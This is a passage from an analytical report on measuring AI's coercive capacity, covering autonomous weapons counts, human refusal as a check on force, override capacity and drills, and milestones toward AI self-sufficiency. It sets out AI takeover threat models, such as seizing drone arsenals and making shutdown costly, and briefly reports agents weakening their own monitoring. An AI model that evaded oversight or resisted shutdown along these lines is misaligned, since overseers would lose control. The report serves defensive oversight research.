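| Two-part test of Simmons-Edler and colleagues | 5,300, plus the program |
| Only weapons whose attacks AI chooses and carries out without approval | 300 |

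The largest total is about 170 times the smallest, although both are for the same arsenal. The two-part test is the best guide to where machine learning has spread in an army. The last row is closest to AI control, but the 5,000 drones that it narrowly excludes should have a separate row, because a software change might be enough to let the model choose the target too.

Some weapons could appear in two rows. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area before crashing into a target, may switch between human approval and AI control from one mission to the next. Under the US directive, such a weapon counts as autonomous whichever mode soldiers use. This is right for estimating what an AI could do with a captured arsenal, but it overstates what AI normally does.

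### Announced, delivered and used

Lists of autonomous weapons usually count weapon models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled a list of 26 military systems from public information for 2019 to 2024. Fourteen were deployed, nine had been demonstrated and three were in development. Twelve of the systems were American, but only four of those were deployed. All four Russian systems were deployed, and all three Chinese ones were still at the demonstration stage. The Chinese figure may reflect secrecy more than the state of China's army.

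A list like this can't show how much force anyone has, because it gives each system one row regardless of how many units are in use. The Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed drone, gets one row, as does Ghost Fleet, an American project for uncrewed ships. CSIS reports that Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. The list also includes systems that are simply unmanned, so a system's inclusion doesn't prove that AI chooses its targets.

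Later figures from Ukraine are better because they count missions and drones. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and that Ukraine fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. But this force depends mostly on human crews. A typical strike with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, takes three to six people.

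The share of these drones with AI guidance in the final approach is missing. CSIS calls automatic target recognition and navigation assistance routine in Ukraine, but "routine" could mean 5% of drones or 50%. Even a known share would need to be broken down by what the AI does, because a model that keeps the camera on a tank the pilot has chosen does much less than one that finds the tank.

CSIS makes conflicting claims about full autonomy in a single paper. It first writes that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. It later writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both could be true if the V2U can find and attack a target alone but can't plan a whole mission. Anyone counting fully autonomous systems would still need to specify which of these abilities is required.

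The largest recent changes in the United States have been to budgets and organisation. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced the Replicator drone programme, started in late 2025 with $225 million. The budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach initial capability by October 2027 and that creating it requires action by Congress.

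| Programme | Stage | Public quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced | None, since it isn't operating yet |
| US Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Buying drones | About $54 billion requested for 2027 |
| China's Jetank drone carrier | Demonstrated by 2024 | No number of units |
| Israel's Lavender | Deployed by 2024 | Software, so units don't apply |
| Russia's Shahed-type drones | Used | About 5,300 in October 2025 |
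| Ukraine's drones of all types | Used | Hundreds of thousands a month |

Only the last two rows give numbers of weapons, and neither separates AI-controlled weapons from the rest. The $54 billion is the figure most likely to mislead, because the press can report a budget request a year or more before any drone arrives, and Congress may approve less. Governments would make this capacity much easier to measure if they published how many units of each model they had ordered, received and fired.

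### Software that recommends targets

Most weapon counts leave out target recommendation software because it doesn't fire weapons. The software combines video, satellite images and other intelligence to pick out possible targets, then proposes them to an officer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Israeli army's Lavender and the American Project Maven as deployed. CSIS reports that the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal programme in March 2026, and describes the system as software that people actually use.

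CSIS argues that the American definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them. Otherwise the rules would apply to the drone but not to the program that selects its target. This is a good reason to count the software, but one program may direct an entire army's drones while another directs none. A census should therefore record how many weapons receive their targets from each program, and whether a person approves each target.

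Ukraine's battle management software, Delta, shows how much armed force could come to depend on a single program. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now keeps drones out of one another's way, helps tell friend from foe and runs AI analysis on live video. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told senators that it connects every drone, sensor and shooting platform in one network. People still command the strikes, but CSIS expects such software to eventually make decisions at every stage from detection to attack.

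The American military has no system this unified. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have their own integration project, and drone manufacturers add their own control software. CSIS considers this a serious weakness and wants the military to own one system that works with every company's drones. Such a system would probably help the military win a war, but it would also put more weapons under common command. Today, an AI that took over one service's software wouldn't automatically control the other services' weapons. The military could reduce the danger by sharing information through one system while each service kept separate controls for approving strikes.

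Human approval is worth counting only if officers really check the targets. Suppose a program proposes 120 targets an hour and one officer reviews them all, which leaves 30 seconds for each. A record of how many the officer rejects would help, but a low rate could mean either that the program is accurate or that the officer has stopped checking. Instructors could test whether officers are checking by planting wrong targets during exercises. If officers caught 95 out of 100, their approval would be a real safeguard, but if they caught only ten, AI would effectively control the strikes.

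### People who can refuse

Anyone who has wanted to use force on a large scale has needed other people to carry it out, and those people can refuse, as when soldiers won't fire on a crowd or guards open a gate. An AI that had turned against people would face the same obstacle.

A drone crew shows how automation could remove that obstacle. CSIS lists a pilot, an operator who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who orders the strike. Suppose a crew has five members, each with a 10% chance of refusing an order to attack civilians, and one refusal stops the mission. The chance that the attack goes ahead is

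0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

With a hundred crews, about 41 of the attacks wouldn't happen, and the refusals would be almost impossible to keep secret. If software let one operator direct all hundred drones, there would be a 90% chance that every attack went ahead.

Soldiers influence one another's decisions about whether to obey orders. One refusal can spread through a unit, but a commander can punish or replace the first person to object. Armies have carried out many massacres with few refusals, so the chance that soldiers will refuse is an unreliable limit on force. An AI system could be a more reliable limit if its developers trained it to reject unlawful orders. But copies of the same model would tend to obey or refuse together, and whoever controlled the updates could retrain them all.

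The replacement of troops is therefore an indicator in its own right, and armies have strong reasons to go ahead with it. One is that a downed drone has no crew to rescue. CSIS reports that when a US F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the operation to rescue its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

Counting the people whose refusal could stop a strike would measure replacement better than counting all soldiers, since an army could turn infantry into drone pilots without shrinking. Personnel records may soon make this easier in the United States, because the memo that Vincent obtained set a December 2026 deadline for giving the services direction on robotics career fields. The job of attaching explosives to drones should last longer than the pilot's job, because software can replace a pilot quite quickly, while Epoch AI's ratings suggest that robots are still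 bad at precise work with small objects.

### Police, surveillance and detention

Most governments use force on their own population far more often than they fight wars, and counts of autonomous weapons capture little of this. The US directive doesn't cover unarmed drones or systems that aren't weapons, so it would exclude a camera network that tracks people. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons made for use against people could be used in law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list one system for a related job, an Indian border defence robot that had reached the demonstration stage.

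AI helps most with finding and identifying people, and much less with arresting and holding them. Suppose a city's cameras identify 5,000 wanted people a day. The 600 police officers on duty work in pairs, and each arrest takes a pair half a shift. Even if they did nothing else, they could arrest only 600 people a day. Better cameras would change whom the police arrested but not how many. Robots would allow more arrests if they could make arrests themselves or take over officers' other work.

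Surveillance also adds to coercive capacity by deterring people. If people know that cameras will recognise them at a protest, a few hundred arrests may keep thousands at home. Governments could measure this deterrent effect by the share of arrests that began with an AI identification. They would need separate counts of police drones and robots that can injure or restrain someone, including those with non-lethal weapons.

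For each prison, a census could record how many people are held behind doors that an AI can lock without a guard's approval, and the number of guards per hundred prisoners. A prison with remote-controlled doors and a dozen guards can operate with the consent of far fewer people than one where two hundred guards carry keys.

Few laws deal with these uses directly. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would forbid the US military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The restriction would not cover police forces, and the bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

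### Nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues consider AI in nuclear systems a greater danger than swarms of autonomous weapons. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions, and they thought swarms were unlikely to cause one soon because production limits and costs made them uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction. Ukraine's use of hundreds of thousands of drones a month weakens their argument about production limits, although most of those drones need crews. Their argument about nuclear weapons still holds, since one mistaken decision could kill millions.

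The number of weapons that AI controls gives almost no early warning of its influence over missile launches, because that number could stay at zero while AI came to shape every decision about whether to launch. A more informative record would list the steps involved, from detecting a missile to assessing the threat, advising leaders, authorising a launch and sending the order. For each step, a government could state whether it uses machine learning and who checks the result.

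Existing commitments mostly concern who authorises the use of force. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Senate's defence bill would forbid the US military from letting AI make that decision. Neither covers the information behind the decision, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would comply with both.

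### Who has to report

Governments keep the most important figures secret, and every other source has some bias. Manufacturers exaggerate what their drones can do, and CSIS complains about "marketing noise". Soldiers learn about enemy weapons partly from wreckage, which can show that a drone carried a camera and a powerful processor, but usually not whether the software or a distant pilot chose the target.

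The UN Register of Conventional Arms collects governments' voluntary reports of their imports and exports of broad types of weapon, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. It does not record whether these weapons are autonomous. It also focuses on transfers between countries, so it contains little information about drones that a country builds and uses itself.

In 2026, a treaty that might have required more was possible. The UN's expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a United Nations committee. According to The Express Tribune (2026), 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The text was meant for the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument,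 according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block the rest. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how, over the last three days of the talks, states weakened a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Løvold favours a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a watered-down agreement and blames opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

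Neither account mentions any duty to report. An agreement to keep talking does not require governments to publish anything about their autonomous weapons. A later instrument could still help measurement indirectly. The ICRC describes a July 2026 draft that required these weapons to be traceable and realistically tested. Either rule would oblige armies to keep records that someone could eventually count.

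The United States should already have some of those records. The directive calls for officials to document in writing, before development and again before fielding, any decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review. Those documents and the files on reviewed weapons should together cover every new weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. The Defense Department could publish how many there are in each category without revealing what any of them can do. These figures would count models, so the department would also need procurement records to count individual weapons.

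### Three measures for armed force

An army at war could report the share of its strikes made without human confirmation. Confirmation should mean that a person saw the particular target and approved an attack on it. Battle management software may already hold much of the evidence, since programs like Delta track drones and carry their video. The army should publish separate shares for attacks on people, vehicles and incoming missiles, because an overall share of 10% could come from ships that shoot down missiles automatically or from drones that hunt for soldiers.

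Approval also goes out of date. If a drone loses contact for 20 minutes after a pilot approves an attack, the truck in its path may by then belong to someone else. The report should therefore include the time between the last human decision and the strike, and the area the weapon could search during that time. The delay is a few seconds for a piloted drone and can be decades for a mine.

An army at peace carries out no strikes, so the second measure is its stock of AI-directed munitions:

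S = D − F − L

where D is the number delivered, F the number fired and L the number lost, broken or scrapped. Suppose an army has 600,000 such drones and would fire 300,000 a month. They would last two months, and after that an AI that had seized them would depend on the factories and on the people who work there. The army should also count the drones that a software update could convert, which would be reachable rather than held and could easily outnumber the rest.

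The last measure is the number of people needed for each strike. Suppose an army makes 10,000 strikes a day, using five-person crews that each fly four missions a day. It would need 12,500 people. If software cut each crew to an engineer and a commander, the army would need 5,000, and there would be 7,500 fewer people who could refuse to take part.

Governments are likely to keep the first two figures secret in wartime, although they could share them with a parliamentary committee. Crew sizes are harder to hide because thousands of soldiers know them and journalists can ask. Crew sizes should also start to fall while people still confirm every strike, so they are the best early warning of the three.

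## Whether people can still take control back

Override capacity is the ability to stop an AI or do without it. An army that has cut its drone crews from five people to two still controls its drones if those two can ground them. The same is true of a power grid, a port or a fleet of robots. Override capacity is harder to measure than the number of machines, because it depends largely on people and can disappear while the equipment stays the same.

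### Six parts of override capacity

Override capacity has at least six parts, and an organisation could measure each of them separately.

| Part | What to measure | How it can fail while the others look sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal authority | Who may order a stop, and how many people must agree | The night shift can reach the switch but has to wait for a manager |
| Disconnection | Share of test stops that work | The stop button sends a request to software that the AI controls |
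| Time | Minutes people need, against minutes before serious harm | Every step works, but the harm comes first |
| Trained staff | Machines per person on duty | There are enough people for one failure but not for hundreds |
| Practised skill | Scores in recent exercises without AI | Everyone has a certificate, but nobody has done the job by hand for years |
| Running the service without AI | Share of normal output that people can sustain | The AI stops at once, and so does the water supply |

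A high score on one part can't make up for a low score on another. Skilled operators can't take back control if they have no way to disconnect the AI or if nobody is authorised to do it. An average of the six scores would hide such a weakness, so an organisation should report its lowest-scoring part.

The time people have is the part that varies most. They can stop a system before it does serious harm only if

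n + d + s < a

where n is the time they take to notice the problem, d the time to decide, s the time to carry out the stop and a the time available. If a town's water towers hold eight hours' supply and an AI stops refilling them, staff who notice after three hours, argue for one and need two to restart the pumps will finish with two hours to spare. If they don't notice until the seventh hour, the towers will run dry.

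People can't easily predict how long they would take to notice that an AI had turned against them, because it might hide what it was doing. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. Some layers of grid control act within seconds, too fast for people to intervene even if they notice immediately, so only equipment that follows fixed rules can override the AI in those layers.

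### Ukraine's power cut

One of the best-known cases of people restoring a power grid by hand followed an attack by human hackers, not AI. On 23 December 2015, the hackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to CyOTE (2025), a programme on industrial cyber security at Idaho National Laboratory.

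E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that Kyivoblenergo, one of the companies attacked, lost 30 substations for three hours and that the attack forced operators to switch to manual mode. They restored power quickly, but restoring the computers took much longer. More than two months later, the affected sites were still running under constraints, according to NDTV. A measure of override capacity should therefore record separately when service returns and when people have their normal controls back.

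The attackers probably first gained access through deceptive emails as early as May 2014. If so, they were inside for up to 19 months before anyone lost power. The companies had plenty of time to stop them but hadn't noticed the intrusion.

Correlated defection could be much harder to recover from. The hackers disconnected local networks, but the power stations and high-voltage lines supplying those networks kept working, so staff could reconnect customers to a live grid. After a national blackout, operators would first have to restart power stations without outside electricity.

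Recovery time also depends on the number of crews. If each substation takes a crew one hour, including the drive, 20 crews can restore 50 substations in three hours, while five crews need ten. Utilities often borrow crews from their neighbours after a storm, but they couldn't do that if every utility had the same problem on the same day.

### Norsk Hydro's return to manual work

In March 2019, attackers hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro with ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays. The ransomware encrypted systems across 160 sites, according to IMD's *Northmen vs. pirates*. Hydro refused to pay and rebuilt its computers from backups.

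Hydro's divisions coped very differently. BTW Media reports that energy production and bauxite mining and refining ran normally early on, while smelting and rolling continued with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shapes suffered most, and Moody's reports that several of the division's plants had to shut down. Pressing plants probably depended more on the records Hydro had lost because they make shapes to order, while a smelter makes much the same metal every day.

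Manual work was expensive even where it succeeded. DNV's *Frontline Insights* reports that Hydro's other divisions kept production almost normal through labour-intensive workarounds. Insurance Journal (2019) reported Hydro's early estimate that the cost would be up to 450 million Norwegian crowns for the first quarter, and the final estimate for the year was 650 to 750 million, or roughly $70 million. The workarounds also required employees who knew how the plants ran, so a company that had replaced those employees with AI would have had nobody to do the work.

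Hydro also hired outside consultants to redesign and recover its networks, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). If thousands of companies lost their systems in the same week, there wouldn't be enough consultants for all of them, and many of their suppliers would be in trouble too.

The attack was in one respect an easier test than a hostile AI would be. Ransomware makes computers useless, so Hydro's staff had to work without them but didn't have to regain control of the machinery from an opponent. The case is therefore good evidence about whether people can run a service by hand, but only weak evidence about whether they could disconnect an AI that resists.

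### San Francisco's stalled robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions without power or in traffic lanes, and that the company eventually suspended service. The figure may count stalls rather than cars, since nine months later Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had only a little over 1,200 cars around San Francisco.

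People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's software handled most of the dark traffic lights. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000. But some cars requested confirmation from remote staff, and there were so many requests at once that the replies came late. The outage also took out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may not have been able to contact staff at all.

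Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo had the authority and the means to do so, but it decided too late. First responders removed at least two of the cars themselves. City officials want first responders to concentrate on emergencies and leave the cars to Waymo, but the company once took almost an hour to respond to the city.

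### How many staff a fleet needs

Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how many remote staff it had for each car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had already reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles on 17 February, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The ratio on the night of the power cut may have been different.

Waymo has more than enough remote agents for an ordinary day. It was providing about 400,000 rides a week, and its cars in California stop for remote help about four times per 100 rides. If the whole fleet stopped at that rate, it would make about 95 requests an hour, or between one and two per agent.

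A power cut changes the sum completely. With one operator for every 40 vehicles, and 30% of vehicles needing help at once, each operator has

40 × 0.3 = 12

vehicles waiting. If a request takes two minutes, the last vehicle waits 22 minutes before anyone looks at it. To finish all the requests within ten minutes, the company would need 2.4 operators for every 40 vehicles, or about one for every 17.

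The delays get worse if vehicles need help repeatedly. Suppose each of the 12 drives for ten minutes after an answer and then reaches another junction it is unsure about. The operator can answer at most 30 requests an hour, so each vehicle gets an answer once every 24 minutes and spends 14 of those minutes standing still. More than half of the affected vehicles would be blocking a road at any moment, even with every part of the system working as designed.

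The number of machines per person is useful only if we also know what share of the machines might need help at the same time. A company could estimate that share from past power cuts and network failures, then calculate the longest that any machine would wait for help.

Having plenty of staff to assist an AI doesn't necessarily mean people can override it. Waymo's agents answer questions from the car, but the car can reject their advice and they don't take over the driving. The power to suspend the whole fleet is a much better measure of human control, and Waymo could report how long a suspension takes.

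*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven self-driving vehicle companies he questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. No federal standards govern the work of these staff. Several companies said their vehicles often pull over or otherwise stop safely if they can't reach staff in time. This is sensible for one car, but if hundreds stop in the same district, they can block the roads that repair crews and ambulances need.

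### Skills that fade

People who supervise a machine for years may forget how to do its job. The evidence from aviation is mixed. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use and graded them on routine and unusual flights. Werfelman (2015) reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

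*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing and concluded that automation does erode fine control of the aircraft. Its much larger sample makes this finding a good reason to doubt that hand-flying skills last indefinitely. The two studies used different tasks, though, and both findings could be correct if pilots keep the basic movements but lose some precision.

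Losing mental skills matters more than losing hand-eye skills when people have to take over a grid or a port, because the work is mostly figuring out what has gone wrong and what to do next. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills tend to stick once people have learned them well, but mental skills require people to stop and think about the situation. If that difference holds outside aviation, the ability to take over could fade faster in control-room staff than in pilots.

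Newer evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help find polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The share of examinations without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous kind of polyp, fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

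This is the study behind the 6% figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The fall was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, because the system switched on and off by date. If the effect is real, occasional unaided work may not be enough to preserve a skill.

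The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI for three months, and the two groups of patients differed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists and nearly doubled the number of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't rule out other differences, such as doctors being busier.

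With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was still below their earlier rate without it. This could be because they had become less attentive even with help, or because the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to keep working without AI and follow everyone for at least a year.

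These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they had learned the job long before AI could help them. A trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier skill to return to. Organisations should therefore record how many of their staff have ever run the service without AI and how recently they practised doing so. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that nobody has yet established a solution to deskilling.

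### What the law requires

The clearest legal duty is in *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which sets out what human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems must include. The people responsible must be able to monitor the system, recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

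None of this applies yet. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product.

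The same amendment clarified that AI which only assists users or optimises performance isn't automatically a safety component. A company could argue that software trading a battery's electricity only optimises performance, and so avoid the duty even if the software moved hundreds of megawatts. The argument would fail if a malfunction endangered people's health or safety, which could depend on how many batteries the software ran. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't protect people's ability to override most weapons.

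Machines come under a separate law, the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Its text on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. The stop can't replace other safeguards. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times.

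The rules for autonomous mobile machines are stricter. If a machine needs a remote supervisor, that person must be able to stop it or move it to a safe position. The machine must also be unable to run while the supervisory function is off. This should make it easier for people to halt a fleet that has turned against them, because they could disable the supervisory function. It also means one network failure could stop every machine in a port at once.

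The Machinery Regulation doesn't yet contain the AI Act's full oversight duties. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must add equivalent requirements, which should apply by 2 August 2028. New robots in the EU will therefore need an emergency stop under the Regulation a year and a half before the fuller rules on overseeing their AI take effect.

In North America, NERC's emergency standards require operators of the high-voltage grid to prepare for restarting it after a blackout and for losing their main control room. EU rules also require restoration plans. These duties preserve some manual skills, but a plan for restarting the grid after a blackout doesn't show that staff could run it normally without AI. A backup control room wouldn't help either if it used the same AI model as the main one.

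### Being able to afford to press the button

Both European laws deal mainly with stopping a machine safely. Neither Article 14 nor the machinery requirements oblige an organisation to keep its service running afterwards, so a company could have an excellent stop button but never use it for fear of interrupting its service.

When people suspect that an AI has turned against them, they usually can't be sure. Stopping it is worthwhile if

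p × H > L

where p is the chance that the AI is hostile, H is the harm it would do if they left it running and L is the harm from stopping it. For a water company, H might be $2 billion and L $50 million. The company should then stop the AI if it thinks the chance of hostility is above 2.5%. If it trains staff to run the pumps by hand, so that stopping the AI costs only $5 million, it should act at 0.25%.

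A good fallback therefore makes people safer even before they use it, because they can act sooner and on weaker evidence. It also keeps false alarms from causing more disruption than people will tolerate. Without a fallback, managers have a strong incentive to explain away each warning, and an AI that understood this could make switching it off very disruptive.

The harm from stopping one system also depends on whether the others are still working. A hospital can manage for a few days without its AI scheduling system if deliveries and electronic records still work. If those have already stopped, switching off the scheduler could lead to deaths. In a correlated defection, every organisation might wait for the others to restore their services before switching off its own AI.

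Governments could measure how reluctant organisations are to take control back from an AI system by asking them in advance what would make them do it. A useful answer would name the person who decides, the evidence that person would need and the losses the organisation would accept. A vague answer, such as "we would assess the situation", would be a reason to expect a delay.

### A drill that could serve as an indicator

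Only a drill can show that a fallback works, because documents and staff ratios can show only that it exists. Governments could use drills to measure the share of essential services that people restore without AI within 24 hours. For each service, officials would set the minimum output the public needs, disconnect the AI at a sample of sites, and check whether output reached that minimum within a day and stayed there for the next two days.

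A drill should also cover all the services at once, because passing separate drills is little evidence that they could cope if AI systems defected together. These results are invented for a small country and give output after 24 hours as a percentage of normal.

| Service | Minimum needed | Separate drill | Joint drill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Drinking water | 80% | 90% | 85% |
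| Emergency calls | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Hospital care | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Food deliveries | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| Card payments | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The country scores five out of six (83%) in the separate drills but only three out of six (50%) in the joint one. Hospitals and food deliveries fail in the joint drill because each relied on another service to keep working. The list of failures is more useful than the percentage because officials can use it to decide where to spend money.

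A single deadline won't suit every service. Ukraine's electricity companies would have passed a 24-hour test even though their controls were still impaired two months later, and some of Hydro's pressing plants would probably have failed it. A day is too long for an intensive care unit to wait. Officials should therefore record output after one hour, one day and one week, and use the 24-hour figure as the headline.

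The rules of the drill would decide whether the result meant anything:

- inspectors choose the sites and dates, and managers learn only which month to expect;
- the normal shift does the work, without extra staff or the AI supplier's engineers;
- staff cut the AI's connection physically, so that success doesn't depend on the AI obeying a command;
- nobody uses another AI system that shares the same model.

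Real disconnections could hurt people, so most drills would have to be partial. A utility could disconnect AI from one district while crews stood by. For a day, hospital staff could make scheduling decisions on paper, without acting on them, and compare them with the AI's. These drills would take staff time and reduce output somewhat, but a country could start with a few dozen sites and add more if the failures justified it.

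A legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS has called for emergency planning for automated vehicles to cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and mass dependence on the vehicles. A drill could include all three if inspectors switched off the mobile network at the test site, had 30% of the vehicles send requests to remote staff at once and counted how many people had no other way to travel.

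Even a demanding drill would probably overestimate override capacity. Staff would know it was an exercise, and the equipment would be intact, whereas a hostile AI might damage machines or lock people out before they disconnected it. A failed drill is stronger evidence than a successful one, because if people can't restore the water supply when the AI is merely absent, they are very unlikely to manage it when the AI is working against them.

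## Where a decisive threshold might lie

A removal test measures how much a sector's output would fall if its AI systems, or its human workers, disappeared. A drill could disconnect the AI to show what people can do without it, or send the people home and leave the machines running. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed three milestones based on this kind of test. They are a good starting point for finding the decisive threshold because they concern what AI gets done in the world rather than how well it does in exams.

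### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra set out the milestones in 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits:

- adequacy: the sector's machines can produce something without people, however little;
- parity: losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people;
- supremacy: output would rise if the people left.

Computers have reached supremacy at chess. A person who joins a computer's team makes the team worse unless they defer to the computer on every move.

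The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. In Cotra's example of farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and they would fall by 100% without farmers, since the tractors would sit idle. Farming therefore relies heavily on machines but hasn't reached adequacy.

Suppose a port normally handles 1,000 containers a day. These invented figures show how it might pass each milestone.

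| Containers a day without people | Containers a day without AI | Milestone reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 900 | None |
| 50 | 700 | Adequacy |
| 500 | 300 | Parity |
| 1,050 | 100 | Supremacy |

A drill without AI would measure the figure in the second column. That figure can fall because AI has taken on more of the work or because the staff have forgotten how to do it. If the machines could handle 500 containers alone, and the staff's unaided output fell from 600 to 400, the port would reach parity even though its machines had not improved.

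The test also needs a time limit. Cotra writes that removing people has always reduced every major sector's output to zero, but this is true only over a long enough period. A driverless metro or an AI that dispatches power stations might run for hours after everyone left, until something broke. An AI would need to pass a test lasting years to survive alone, but might need to last only a few weeks to hold out until people gave in. Officials should therefore estimate output after a day, a month and a year.

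Cotra thinks AI research and AI production will set the pace for other sectors. AI production covers chips, chip factories, the machines inside them, power stations and everything else AI runs on. When she wrote the post, she thought AI research would probably stop within weeks if AI agents had to do it alone, although she wouldn't have been shocked if it had already reached adequacy. She expected AI research to reach parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. AI production would come later because companies have to build the machines.

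Cotra thinks AI systems could trivially take over the world if AI production reached supremacy, because every country would by then rely on a fully automated military. That would make supremacy an upper limit on the decisive threshold, which could be far lower. Parity would be a more useful warning. Beyond parity, switching off the AI would reduce a sector's output more than sending all its workers home, so managers would hesitate even if they had good evidence of danger. But accountancy could reach parity without giving AI control of any weapons, so parity matters most in the sectors that supply power, goods and force.

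### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra has also defined a milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, that is harder to reach than adequacy in AI production but easier than supremacy. In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she describes it as a set of AI systems and supporting chips, power supplies and robots that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to repair their buildings and power lines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. Over time they would also have to cope with shortages, pollution and geomagnetic storms.

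Self-sufficiency is much harder to reach than adequacy. Suppose 20% of an AI population's chips wear out each year and its robots can replace only a quarter of those. The robots are producing chips without people, so they have reached adequacy. But the stock of working chips shrinks by 15% a year and halves in a little over four years. To be self-sufficient, the AI population would have to make chips at least as fast as they wear out.

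Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still built and maintained the power stations, a very capable AI might not build the robots it needed before the electricity failed. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of her definition. It also suits the measurement of physical capacity, since a model that could run a mine but has no access to one doesn't count. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own production.

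### How many people AI still needs

The only direct test of whether AI could sustain itself without people would be for everyone to die, so Cotra wants researchers to map the AI supply chain and track how many people it needs. In her debate with Lee, she guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people.

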